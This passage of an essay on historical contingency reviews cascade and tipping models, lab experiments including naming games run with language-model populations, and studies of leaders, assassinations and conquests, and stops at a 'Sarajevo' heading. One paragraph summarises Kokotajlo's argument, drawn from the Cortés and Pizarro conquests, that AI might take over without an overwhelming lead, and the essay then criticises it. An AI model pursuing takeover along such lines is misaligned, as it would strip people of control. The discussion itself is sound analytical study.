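In general, if F(r) is the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than r, the share rioting at each step is

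r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the thresholds become more spread out, the riot grows gradually to about six people. When the standard deviation passes about 12.2, it jumps to nearly 100.

One person's character can therefore decide what a crowd does, but only if everyone else's thresholds form an almost unbroken chain, and such chains break easily. If crowds of 100 are drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common, more than half of them produce at most one rioter. In simulations by Granovetter's group where people pay more attention to their friends, the crowd that would otherwise have produced 100 rioters most often produced one, while the altered crowd rarely produced more than five to ten.

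According to Macy and Evtushenko (2020), a little unpredictability in each person makes the outcome less sensitive to who is present. In Granovetter's example, this could happen because anyone might join the lone window-breaker on a whim. There would then be two rioters, the people with threshold 2 would join them, and the riot would spread to everyone.

Any single crowd also matters less when incidents are repeated. Granovetter considers a city where each incident has a 10 per cent chance of becoming a large riot. The chance that the city has avoided a large riot is 90 per cent after one incident and 35 per cent after ten, and would be about 0.5 per cent after fifty. Who happens to turn up may determine how one crowd behaves, but it hardly changes the city's chance of eventually having a riot. The model stops when people stop joining, so it can't show whether a riot has lasting effects.

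### Cascades on networks

Everyone in Granovetter's basic model can see everyone else. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), the sociologist Duncan Watts instead gave each person a limited number of contacts. People act once a certain fraction of their contacts have acted. If that fraction is 0.18, someone with five contacts acts as soon as one of them does, because one fifth is more than 0.18, while someone with six waits until two have acted.

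A single person can set off a cascade through a very large network only if the people who are easy to tip form a connected cluster that stretches across it. Let z be the average number of contacts, pₖ the share of people with k contacts, and ρₖ the chance that someone with k contacts will act after just one of them does. In a random network, large cascades become possible when

Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ > z

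This means that, in the early stages, each person who acts must tip more than one other on average.

With a threshold of 0.18, a shock can spread through the whole network when people have between about one and six contacts each. With fewer contacts the network is too fragmented, and with more, most people have too many contacts for any one of them to sway them. Networks just inside the upper limit are the easiest to mistake for stable ones. In one set of 1,000 trials, nearly every shock died out quickly, but one that looked no different beforehand spread through the whole network.

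Well-connected people have more influence in some networks than in others. When cascades are rare, a person with ten times the average number of contacts is about ten times as likely to start one. But in a random network near the upper limit, hardly anyone has far more contacts than average, so ordinary people start most cascades. Watts suggests that an innovation's success may depend less on the innovators than on how early adopters are connected. *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019) describes real cases where thresholds matter but adoption doesn't spread from a single starting point, for instance because some people adopt spontaneously.

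Failures can also pass back and forth between networks. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) describes a network of power stations and a network of computers, in which each station needs one computer to control it and each computer needs one station for electricity. When some stations fail, others lose their connection to the main grid and stop working. The computers they powered then fail, which cuts off other computers and shuts down more stations.

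Two random networks tied together in this way collapse if the average number of connections per node is below about 2.45, whereas a single network survives until the average falls to 1. With an average of 2.5, a single network would hold together until about 60 per cent of its nodes had failed at random, but the linked pair collapses after about 2 per cent have failed. At that point, the working share of the system drops from half to almost nothing.

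With four connections per node, a pair of interdependent networks can lose almost 39 per cent of its nodes before it collapses, so a small failure is catastrophic only when the system is already close to this threshold. Buldyrev and colleagues also found that networks with a few highly connected hubs, which usually withstand random failures well, become more fragile when they depend on each other, because a hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other.

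### Sandpiles and femtorisks

In the models so far, somebody has to choose numbers that put the system near a threshold. The physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld wanted to explain how a system could get there by itself. In a common version of their model, each square of a grid holds a few grains of sand. A square that reaches four grains topples and sends one grain to each of its four neighbours, and grains that cross the edge of the grid are lost. A grain that lands on a square holding one has no further effect, but a grain that lands on a square holding three, surrounded by others that also hold three, may start an avalanche across much of the grid.

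Sand builds up where there is too little and slides where there is too much, so the pile keeps returning to a barely stable state, a tendency called self-organised criticality. The sandpile model is an abstraction rather than a realistic account of sand, as a textbook from Green Tea Press stresses.

Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld (1987), in *Self-Organized Criticality*, simulated a sandpile on a grid of 2,500 squares and found that the frequency of avalanches of size s fell roughly as 1/s. On that pattern, an avalanche that affects between 100 and 1,000 squares is about as likely as one that affects between 10 and 100. Every avalanche starts with a single grain, so the size of the cause is almost useless for predicting the size of the effect, which depends on where the grain lands and how the rest of the pile is arranged.

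Yet the sandpile has no decisive moments. Even after the largest avalanche, it keeps collecting grains, and much later its general condition is the same as it would have been without the avalanche. Even if an avalanche above a certain size destroyed the pile for good, the grain that started it would be only a trigger, because grains keep falling and a later one would eventually have had the same effect.

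*Dealing with femtorisks in international relations* (Frank, Collins and colleagues, 2014) applies related ideas to politics. A femtorisk is a threat from an actor that seems insignificant alone, such as a rogue trader or a small group of dissidents, but can destabilise the much larger systems around it. The prefix "femto" means a millionth of a billionth, but the paper uses it figuratively.

One example is the Arab Spring, which began after Mohamed Bouazizi set himself on fire in Tunisia in December 2010. By 2012, governments had fallen in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen, and Syria was in civil war. But the region was already under strain. Arab states had imported half of their food between 2006 and 2010, which left them exposed to rising prices, and their cities had many unemployed young people.

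Frank and colleagues suggest that planners should treat the chance that a critical system contains a femtorisk as close to 1. If they are right, removing one femtorisk may achieve little, because there are probably others. Their examples come from crises that did happen. To know how often a small act matters, one would also have to count the similar acts that led to nothing, as Watts could in his simulations.

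### Path dependence

An urn model named after the mathematician George Pólya shows how early accidents can have lasting effects without any threshold. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats. The share of red balls eventually settles near a fixed value, but at the start every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

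After n draws, the share of the original variance that remains is on average

2 / (n + 2)

The first draw settles a third of the uncertainty, the first ten settle five sixths, and the next ninety settle about 15 per cent more. Early draws matter more only because there are fewer balls in the urn when they happen.

The influence of the first draw depends heavily on how many balls the urn starts with. If it starts with s balls, half of each colour, the share of variance left after n draws is s/(n + s). With 1,000 balls of each colour, the first draw settles only 0.05 per cent of the variance. A single accident can shape a new technology or institution much more than it can shape something that already involves billions of people.

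Lasting effects also depend on accurate copying. Suppose the person adds a ball of the wrong colour 1 per cent of the time. The share of red balls then drifts towards a half whatever happened at the start, but extremely slowly. The urn has to hold about a million billion times as many balls before the expected effect of an early lead halves. If the person makes a mistake 25 per cent of the time, it has to hold only four times as many.

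The economist W. Brian Arthur used related mathematics in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) to explain how one technology can drive out another. In his model, buyers with different tastes arrive in a random order, and each technology becomes more attractive as more people use it. Suppose, for example, that two technologies are equally popular at first, and that buyers give up their favourite once the other is ten users ahead. Eventually one gets that far ahead, and every later buyer chooses it.

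This takes 100 buyers on average. The first buyer raises the chance that their choice will win from 50 to 55 per cent, which settles only 1 per cent of the variance in the outcome. The first ten buyers together settle an average of 10 per cent. The final result could easily have been different, as in Pólya's urn, but no single buyer does much to determine it.

The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Typists learned the QWERTY keyboard because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that QWERTY's early lead let it survive even though the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s was faster.

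Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found that the main evidence for Dvorak, a US Navy study from the 1940s, was poorly designed, and that August Dvorak may have been involved in it. A more careful government test in 1956 found no benefit from retraining typists. They also argued that if a rival technology were much better, somebody could make money by helping people switch.

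Their criticism leaves open the possibility that historical accidents decided which keyboard won, but it suggests that the accidents people leave in place may mostly be those that do them little harm. That reassurance depends on people being able to try the alternative and profit from it, as they can when a company offers a new keyboard. They could not do so under a world government that forbade rivals.

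### Whether civilisation is such a system

Mathematics can show under what conditions a small event can transform a large system, but not that human civilisation meets those conditions. Even a well-documented crisis may fit several models.

Before the financial crisis of 2008, for example, the market in credit default swaps, a kind of insurance against unpaid debts, grew from $180 billion in 1998 to $58 trillion in 2007. Frank and colleagues discuss the view of Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England that the banks' search for higher returns had already made the financial system critical. On this view, risky mortgages were one grain of sand too many, and some other bad investment might have had the same effect. Frank and colleagues ask whether new connections between institutions instead activated dangers that had been there all along. In that case, fewer connections might have prevented the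 crisis. Because risk and connectivity were both increasing, their effects are hard to separate.

More connections may not always make a system more dangerous. In Watts's model, adding contacts beyond a certain point makes large cascades rarer but bigger. In Buldyrev and colleagues' model, connections within each network are protective, and the danger comes from the networks' dependence on each other.

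Watts wrote in 2002 that there were too few data on the sizes of real cascades to tell which systems followed which pattern. Proverbio and colleagues cite recent work suggesting that several widely accepted examples of sudden shifts in ecology and the climate may not be true critical transitions. Anyone claiming that civilisation is near a tipping point needs evidence that it has more than one self-sustaining state and that something is pushing it towards the boundary between them. Researchers can settle such questions for yeast by repeating experiments, which is impossible for a civilisation.

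## Laboratory experiments on chance, tipping and repeated histories

When a song becomes a hit or a custom dies out, nobody can see how often the same beginning would have led to a different outcome. In an experiment, researchers can start from the same conditions several times. If the outcomes differ, something along the way mattered, and researchers can sometimes go back and find out what it was.

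### The Music Lab

Hit songs do far better than average ones, yet experts are poor at predicting which songs will be hits. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested whether both facts could result from people influencing one another's choices. They set up a website, the Music Lab, where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked.

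Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. Their downloads measured each song's quality, meaning how popular it was when visitors couldn't see what others had chosen. The site randomly assigned each of the other visitors to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world, so the experiment ran history eight times from the same starting point.

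In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular and the unpopular ones less popular than among visitors who chose independently. The hits also differed from world to world. Some differences would arise by luck even if nobody followed anyone else, so the researchers repeatedly split the independent visitors into two random halves and compared them. A song's share of downloads differed more between worlds than between the halves. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

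The first experiment scattered the songs across a grid. A second listed them in order of popularity, which made other listeners' choices harder to ignore. Success became both more unequal and less predictable.

Someone who saw only one of these worlds would have found wide agreement about which songs were best, and might reasonably have concluded that those songs had succeeded on merit. Salganik and colleagues point out that success therefore looks predictable in retrospect. Anyone who explains why a religion or a technology won could be under the same illusion.

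The experiment doesn't show how much the first few downloads decided, because the researchers compared only the final results. An early lead attracts more downloads, as in Pólya's urn, but listeners' own tastes act like balls already in the urn at the start, so one early download probably changed little by itself. Real markets may be less predictable than the Music Lab, because advertising and reviews add to the influence of other buyers, and because the site's visitors couldn't discuss the songs with one another.

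### Committed minorities

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) studied what happens when a few people push for one outcome, whereas nobody in the Music Lab was trying to make a particular song win. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both people in a pair suggested a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partners' choices, and didn't know how large the group was. Every group soon settled on a single name.

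The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the total, and by the end an average of 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name. In the other five they made up between 25 and 31 per cent, and most of the group adopted the new name every time. Minorities of 25 to 27 per cent converted between 72 and 100 per cent of the others. The largest minority that failed was 21 per cent, one person short of 25 per cent in a group of 24.

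A simple model accounts for the sharp change. In it, each person remembers about the last 12 rounds and uses whichever name seems most likely to match the next partner's. If a quarter of partners use the new name, chance alone will make it fill more than half of someone's memory about 1.4 per cent of the time. If 15 per cent use it, this happens about 0.07 per cent of the time. Each person who switches makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else. Below the threshold, converts switch back because they keep meeting people who use the old name. Above it, people adopt the new name faster than others drop it.

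The result is unlikely to be luck, even with only ten groups. If the size of the minority made no difference, the chance that the five largest minorities would all do better than the five smallest would be 1 in 252. The importance of any one person is less certain. In one pair of groups, the successful minority had just one more member than the one that failed, but the two groups contained different people, so chance may have played a part. The extra person also could not have changed the outcome without the others who were already refusing to conform.

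Centola and colleagues stress that the 25 per cent threshold is not universal. Their participants cared about the old name only for the money it earned them, whereas people outside the laboratory are often attached to their customs. In the model, the threshold rises with longer memory but stays well below half.

### Populations of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli later repeated the naming game with groups of language models, usually 24 copies of the same one, which chose letters instead of names. Each copy received a record of its last five interactions. The groups still agreed on a letter, although nothing in the copies' instructions mentioned a group.

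The models did not choose M at random. In one test, a model with no history picked Q and M about equally often, but by its third interaction, its responses to earlier successes and failures had raised M's share to 56 per cent. M then turned up in more successful matches, which made it more popular still. A group's choice between two seemingly equal options can therefore be fairly predictable from how its members respond to each other.

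This bias also affected how easily a minority could overturn a convention. With one model, a minority of 2 per cent was enough, or a single copy among 48. With another, it took 67 per cent, and with a third, some groups abandoned the weaker letter without any committed members. The single copy changed what the whole group did only because the group's existing convention was so weak. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that the threshold also depends on population size. It levels off only in large populations, and in small ones it can vary a lot from run to run.

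Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg objected that the models may just be recognising the game from their training data and reproducing its known result. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues answer that knowing the game wouldn't tell a model which letter should win. A model that had learned to stick with the winning letter would also resist a committed minority, and these models often gave way. That is a good reply about tipping, but it doesn't make the models a reliable guide to how people behave.

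*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve models directly with the human results. All were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so newer and larger models may behave differently. Seven had a measurable threshold. Two tipped at 20 per cent and five needed 30 or 40 per cent, whereas the human groups had tipped between 21 and 25 per cent. Small changes in presentation could also have a large effect. One model formed a convention in 90 per cent of runs when a sentence described its character, and in none when a table gave the same description. Bin Tareaf also notes that the human threshold comes from a single experiment.

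### Twelve populations of bacteria

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestor. They were genetically identical except for a harmless marker in half of them. Every day, his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population into a flask of fresh food, where the bacteria go through six or seven generations before the food runs out. The experiment had passed 75,000 generations by the time *Bacterial evolution during human infection*, a review of related work, was published in 2021. The laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them.

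The twelve populations evolved in many of the same ways. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, reports that they all adapted to their food quickly at first and then more slowly, evolved larger cells, and lost the ability to feed on ribose, a sugar. At least three genes changed in all twelve.

Blount warns that these changes may reflect the populations' shared ancestry rather than inevitability, because a common starting point can leave only a few paths open. He cites work on digital organisms in which those with no evolutionary history reached many different end states, and the range narrowed as history accumulated. Because all twelve populations started from the same ancestor, the experiment can show how much later accidents matter but not how much the outcome depended on that ancestor.

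One of the twelve populations evolved the ability to feed on citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't do when oxygen is present. The food contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate as of glucose. A weak citrate user appeared shortly before generation 31,500, and soon after generation 33,000 its descendants had become so good at using citrate that the population grew several times larger. Thirty years after the experiment began, none of the other eleven populations had done the same (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018, *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*).

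Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested two explanations for the change. It might have required only one extremely rare mutation, which could have occurred in any flask at any time, or earlier mutations might have prepared this population for it. They thawed samples from different points in the population's past and let them evolve again. If a single rare mutation was enough, early and late samples should have produced citrate users equally often.

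The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples from the first 15,000 generations. Thirteen of the 270 samples they tested produced citrate users, and all thirteen came from generation 20,000 or later. The population had therefore become capable of the change more than 10,000 generations before it happened, which is over four years at the experiment's pace.

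Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012), in *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, traced the change through three stages. In the first, potentiation, at least two earlier mutations made citrate use possible. By then, three lineages were living in the flask. In the replays, 8 of 37 samples from the lineage that eventually succeeded produced citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two.

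Next came actualisation, when a cell accidentally duplicated a stretch of its DNA. This put a copy of the gene for taking in citrate, which is normally off when oxygen is present, beside a genetic switch that works in oxygen. When the researchers made the same change in a cell from the prepared lineage, the cell barely grew on citrate and had only a 1 per cent advantage over its unaltered relatives. In the last stage, refinement, descendants gained more copies of the new arrangement and began to use citrate efficiently. The population expanded about 1,500 generations, or seven to eight months, after the first known citrate users appeared.

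Preparation alone may not have been enough. Leon and colleagues argue that the population also had to keep its potential for the change until competition within the flask subsided.

Some critics think the experiment exaggerates the role of history. Minnich and Hovde, in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, argue that Lenski's strain lacked a working copy of a key gene, and that with another common strain, citrate users would probably have evolved quickly in all twelve flasks. In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor reports that other scientists had prompted some *E. coli* to use citrate sooner, and calls the resulting dispute mostly semantic. If the critics are right, it is not rare for the species as a whole to evolve citrate use. The replay results would still hold, because they compare early and late members of the same population under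 the same conditions.

Part of the confusion comes from the word "contingency". *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* explains that people use it both for an unlikely event and for an event that becomes likely only after some other event. The replays show that citrate use was contingent in that it depended on earlier events, but it remained very rare even in bacteria where those events had happened.

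### Events, conditions and minorities

Of these experiments, the bacterial one comes closest to containing a decisive event, since the duplication happened in one cell at one time. But the new arrangement worked poorly when the researchers put many copies of it into the ancestor, so the earlier mutations were essential too. Without that duplication, the lineage carrying those mutations might still have produced another citrate user later, as it sometimes did in the replays. The duplication was therefore partly a trigger. It was more than that if the lineage would otherwise have died out before producing another citrate user, which was possible because it was competing with other lineages.

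In the Music Lab, thousands of small choices determined which songs won, and no one person decided the outcome. Even with agency this diffuse, the results differed greatly between worlds.

The naming experiment is the best evidence here for what a few people acting together can do. Members of the minority had no more power than anyone else and only had to refuse to change. But the researchers recruited them, told them what to do and introduced them all at once. Outside a laboratory, assembling a quarter of the population might take most of the effort, and whatever brought those people together might be the real cause of the change. A custom can also become vulnerable without an organised minority. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler study groups whose members' preferences gradually change while pressure to conform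 keeps the old norm in place.

These results are hard to apply to civilisation because it is so much larger. One person is about 4 per cent of a group of 24, while a quarter of the world's population is about two billion people. Centola and colleagues' model predicts that the threshold stays near a quarter in large populations, but it assumes that people meet at random. People mostly meet their neighbours and colleagues, so a group that is a minority overall could be the majority in one town, and its convention could spread from there. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite studies of real linguistic and social changes in which minorities as small as 0.3 per cent succeeded.

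The rules were also fixed. The people who preferred the old name couldn't organise a committed minority of their own, or pass a rule against the new one. The winners couldn't use their success to make the new name permanent either, whereas MacAskill expects a world government to outlast its rivals by doing just that for itself.

The experiments with people ended too soon to show how long their results would have lasted. Lenski's experiment with bacteria has run for decades, but his laboratory supplies the same food every day and keeps the populations separate. In the wild, the first of these bacteria to feed on citrate, which did so poorly, would have had to compete with other species that already fed on it.

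## Historical tests of what leaders and small groups can change

Thomas Carlyle wrote in 1841 that the "history of the world is but the biography of great men". Leo Tolstoy took the opposite view in *War and Peace* and called kings the slaves of history. He argued that Napoleon could not have invaded Russia if enough of his soldiers had refused to serve, so a corporal who re-enlisted was as much a cause of the war as the emperor. Friedrich Engels thought that without Napoleon, somebody else would have filled his place.

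Lenski's laboratory can thaw earlier bacteria and rerun their evolution, but nobody can rerun French history without Napoleon. Economists have instead used chance events that removed one leader and spared another as rough experiments.

In *The Hero in History* (1943), the philosopher Sidney Hook distinguished "eventful" people from "event-making" ones. An eventful person happens to stand at a fork in history, like the Dutch boy of legend who saved a town by putting his finger in a leaking dyke. An event-making person helps create the fork and takes the less likely path through unusual ability. Hook's main example was Lenin, without whom he thought the Bolsheviks would not have taken power in 1917. Arkhipov was mostly eventful, because he happened to be aboard the one submarine where his consent was needed. A moment can be decisive even if the person at the fork is quite ordinary.

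### Leaders who died in office

Economic growth under a leader doesn't reliably show what the leader achieved, partly because leaders can lose their jobs when the economy is failing. Jones and Olken (2005) avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accidents, because the timing of these deaths was unrelated to the economy. For the 57 such deaths between 1945 and 2000 with enough data, they compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it.

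A new leader may be better or worse than the old one, so growth should rise after some deaths and fall after others. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction. The average change was close to zero, but the variance was 31 per cent higher than normal. This implies that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five in six leaders) adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 2 to 6 per cent of the time, depending on the test.

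Mozambique is one of their most dramatic cases. Its economy shrank by an average of 7.7 per cent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land and died in a plane crash in 1986. It grew by 2.4 per cent a year under his successor, who moved towards free markets and peace with the rebels.

The effect came from autocracies. Among the 29 autocrats, a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changed annual growth by about 2.1 percentage points, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect. The change was clearest after the deaths of nine autocrats who ruled without political parties. Jones and Olken think this fits the sociologist Max Weber's view that individuals matter most where institutions are weak, though nine deaths is a small sample.

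These effects are large for the people who live through them. If a leader raised annual growth by 1.5 percentage points for ten years, the country would end up about 16 per cent richer. But if growth then returned to 2 per cent a year, the country would be only about seven and a half years ahead of where it would have been. Over several centuries, the effect is mostly that the country reaches a given level of wealth slightly sooner.

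Death makes the timing of a change random, but not the choice of successor. Hereditary monarchy comes closer to random selection because birth determines who rules. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) uses inbreeding in European dynasties between the tenth and eighteenth centuries as a source of accidental differences in ability. Royal families did not know that inbreeding was harmful, and much of it was hidden in earlier generations. The parents of Carlos II of Spain were uncle and niece, but their ancestors had married relatives so often that he was as inbred as a child of siblings.

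Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 339 monarchs in 13 states. They took their ratings of ability from an early twentieth-century historian, who might have rated a king highly because his kingdom did well. To reduce this bias, they used each monarch's degree of inbreeding, which was fixed before the reign began, to predict ability. They estimate that a ruler one standard deviation more able gained about 16 per cent more territory and 14 per cent more urban population during a reign. Where parliaments limited the monarch's power, ability made almost no difference.

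Kings often gained territory that other kings lost, so their effect on Europe as a whole must have been smaller than their effect on any one state. A gifted king could redraw a border without changing much about how Europeans lived.

### Skill or luck

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, studied the same question without relying on deaths. They shuffled the order in which each country's leaders served, keeping the length of each leader's time in office the same. If leaders affect growth, growth should be more consistent within their real terms than within the shuffled ones. The real terms fitted the data better than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffles. The result implies that differences between leaders explain about 24 per cent of the variation in growth within countries. Their estimate of a good leader's effect is almost the same as Jones and Olken's.

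Berry and Fowler also found effects in autocracies and in countries that had switched between autocracy and democracy, but little evidence of any in stable democracies. They suggest that democracies may choose leaders of more similar quality. In that case, a democratic leader could still do great damage, but voters would rarely elect one who did.

Even though leaders matter, it is hard to tell which ones did. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated each leader's contribution to economic growth separately and could not distinguish 602 of 646 from zero, because growth is so noisy. They estimate that the quality of leaders varies by about 1.3 percentage points of growth a year, while luck and other short-term factors move a country's growth by about 4.6 points from one year to the next. Even averaged over six years in office, that noise would typically amount to about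 1.9 points, more than the difference between a good leader and an average one.

Assuming all leaders are equally good would be more accurate than judging them by average growth in office. The list of leaders who do stand out is also odd. It includes Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon as bad for growth, partly because Europe was booming at the time, and omits Deng Xiaoping, who is often credited with China's boom.

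Easterly and Pennings also challenge the idea that autocrats affect growth more than democratic leaders do. The quality of leaders seems to vary more in autocracies, but the difference could be due to chance. Growth is also much noisier in autocracies, so autocrats are no more likely than democratic leaders to show a clear effect.

This does not refute Jones and Olken, whose estimate of how much leaders vary is close to Easterly and Pennings's. But it does undermine most stories about particular leaders. If we cannot tell from sixty years of economic data which presidents helped their economies, we should be wary of confident claims about which individuals changed the world.

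### Assassinations that succeeded or failed

In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) concluded that small amounts of luck can have a pronounced effect on history. After Abraham Lincoln was killed in 1865, Benjamin Disraeli said that assassination "has never changed the history of the world".

Assassins tend to strike in troubled times, so a country's later troubles may have other causes. Jones and Olken dealt with this by comparing attempts that killed a national leader with attempts that failed. In 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded, because bad weather had forced him to take a train instead of flying. In 1976, a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed bystanders. Of the 298 reported attempts between 1875 and 2004, 59 killed the leader. The main comparison uses only the 251 attempts in which the assassin fired the gun or set off the bomb. Conditions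 were broadly similar before the successful and failed attempts.

An autocracy was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy by the following year if its leader died in an assassination attempt than if the leader survived one. The gap was 19 points after ten years but much smaller after twenty. Killing a democratic leader had no detectable effect on institutions. A leader's death also seemed to intensify small wars already under way, and weaker evidence suggests that it helped to end large ones. It had no detectable effect on whether new wars began.

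This is good evidence of contingency, because the path of a bullet can change how a country is governed for at least a decade. But the average effect of an assassination attempt on democracy is small, because about three quarters of attempts fail and failures seem to make democracy slightly less likely.

These studies measure changes over years or decades, and a change that lasts for ten years may still disappear within a century, as the fading effect after twenty years illustrates. The studies could also miss rare events. If one leader's death in 200 had enormous consequences, a sample of 57 deaths would have about a 75 per cent chance of including no such death.

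A change that affected the whole world would be even harder to detect. Jones and Olken's study of growth adjusts for anything that affected all countries in the same year. This is sensible for studying one country, but if a leader's death altered growth everywhere, the adjustment would remove most of the effect. The studies are therefore least able to detect the kind of event that could settle humanity's future, so we have to look at individual cases to study such events.

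### Cortés and Pizarro

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and by August 1521 he had taken the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan. In November 1532, Francisco Pizarro, with 168 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa, although the emperor's army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. These are probably the best-known cases of a small group overthrowing a large state.

Technology clearly helped the Spaniards. They had steel swords, armour, horses and guns, and Pizarro's men killed thousands of Atahualpa's mostly unarmed attendants without losing anyone. But Cortés had the same weapons in June 1520, when the Aztecs drove him out of Tenochtitlan and killed hundreds of his men. He could return because Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state and old enemy of the Aztecs, took him in. Fewer than a thousand Spaniards took part in the final siege, alongside tens of thousands of local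 allies.

Disease did much of the damage. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the new Aztec emperor within months. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed Atahualpa's father several years before Pizarro arrived, and the struggle over the succession became a civil war. Atahualpa won, but Pizarro captured him just as the war was ending. Peoples whom the Incas had conquered then allied with Pizarro and helped the Spaniards survive a huge siege of Cusco in 1536. The last Inca stronghold held out until 1572.

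In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from these conquests that a modest technological lead, experience and skilful diplomacy can be enough for a small group to take over a large region. AI might therefore not need an overwhelming lead to take over, he argues. He adds Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal in the early sixteenth century, because disease gave the Portuguese no advantage there.

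That example weakens the claim that disease explains everything. But Albuquerque captured ports that he could supply and defend by sea, which is much easier than ruling millions of people inland. The heavy reliance on allies can also support either side. Kokotajlo can say that recruiting allies is how a small group takes over, but one could equally say that the conquest of Mexico was largely a war between Mexican states, in which the Spaniards gained the most. After the defeat of 1520, the Aztecs offered Tlaxcala an alliance, and some of its leaders wanted to accept. If Tlaxcala had accepted, Cortés would probably have died there, so its council's decision may have mattered more than any he made.

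Cortés was unusually able, and Hook might have called him event-making. But he was replaceable. The governor of Cuba had sent Pánfilo de Narváez with a larger force to arrest him and take over, and Cortés kept his command only by defeating Narváez and recruiting his men. Without Cortés, smallpox and Spanish ships would have kept arriving. Another commander might have taken decades longer or left more of the Aztec state in place, but Mexico would probably still have lost its independence.

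These two conquests are weaker evidence against luck than two independent ones would be, because Pizarro knew what Cortés had done and also took an emperor hostage. Other Spanish expeditions failed. Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. Hernando de Soto landed in Florida in 1539 with about 600 men, lost roughly half of them and conquered nothing. Spanish weapons and diseases made conquest possible, but conquest also required a state that could be captured at its centre and neighbours who wanted it to fall.

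### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers whether the United States could have used this monopoly to create a singleton, either by threatening a first strike or by bargaining for a strong world government. The idea was plausible at the time. Bertrand Russell, for example, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war if it refused international control of atomic energy.

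The monopoly was much weaker than it sounds. Declassified US government figures put the stockpile at 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. According to the historian David Alan Rosenberg's *The Origins of Overkill* (1983), the bombs were stored unassembled until 1948, and 39 men needed more than two days to put one together. Only about 30 aircraft could carry them.

In May 1949, an American military committee estimated the effects of dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It expected up to 2.7 million deaths and a loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but not surrender. The Soviet Union had recently lost about ten times as many people in the Second World War and kept fighting. The Soviet army might also have responded to the bombing by occupying much of western Europe. During the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, the United States sent bombers to Britain as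 a warning, but the blockade went on for months.

A larger arsenal would have changed this calculation, and the United States might have built one sooner if it had made that its overriding aim. But American leaders did not want to conquer the world. They were bringing their troops home, and in 1946 they proposed handing control of atomic energy to an international authority under the Baruch Plan, which the Soviet Union rejected. They also thought they had more time. As late as July 1949, American intelligence considered 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

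The United States therefore had a lead in one important technology, but probably not a decisive strategic advantage. At first it had too few nuclear weapons to dominate the world, and its monopoly had ended by the time they were becoming numerous. It also never had the will to dominate. A lead that grew faster, or that let its owner stop rivals from catching up, could have turned out differently.

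The period might still have been close to decisive. If a different president had been willing to fight a preventive war, or if the two sides had agreed on international control of nuclear weapons, the arms race would have gone differently. We can't say how likely either was, but people in power seriously discussed both.

### Sarajevo

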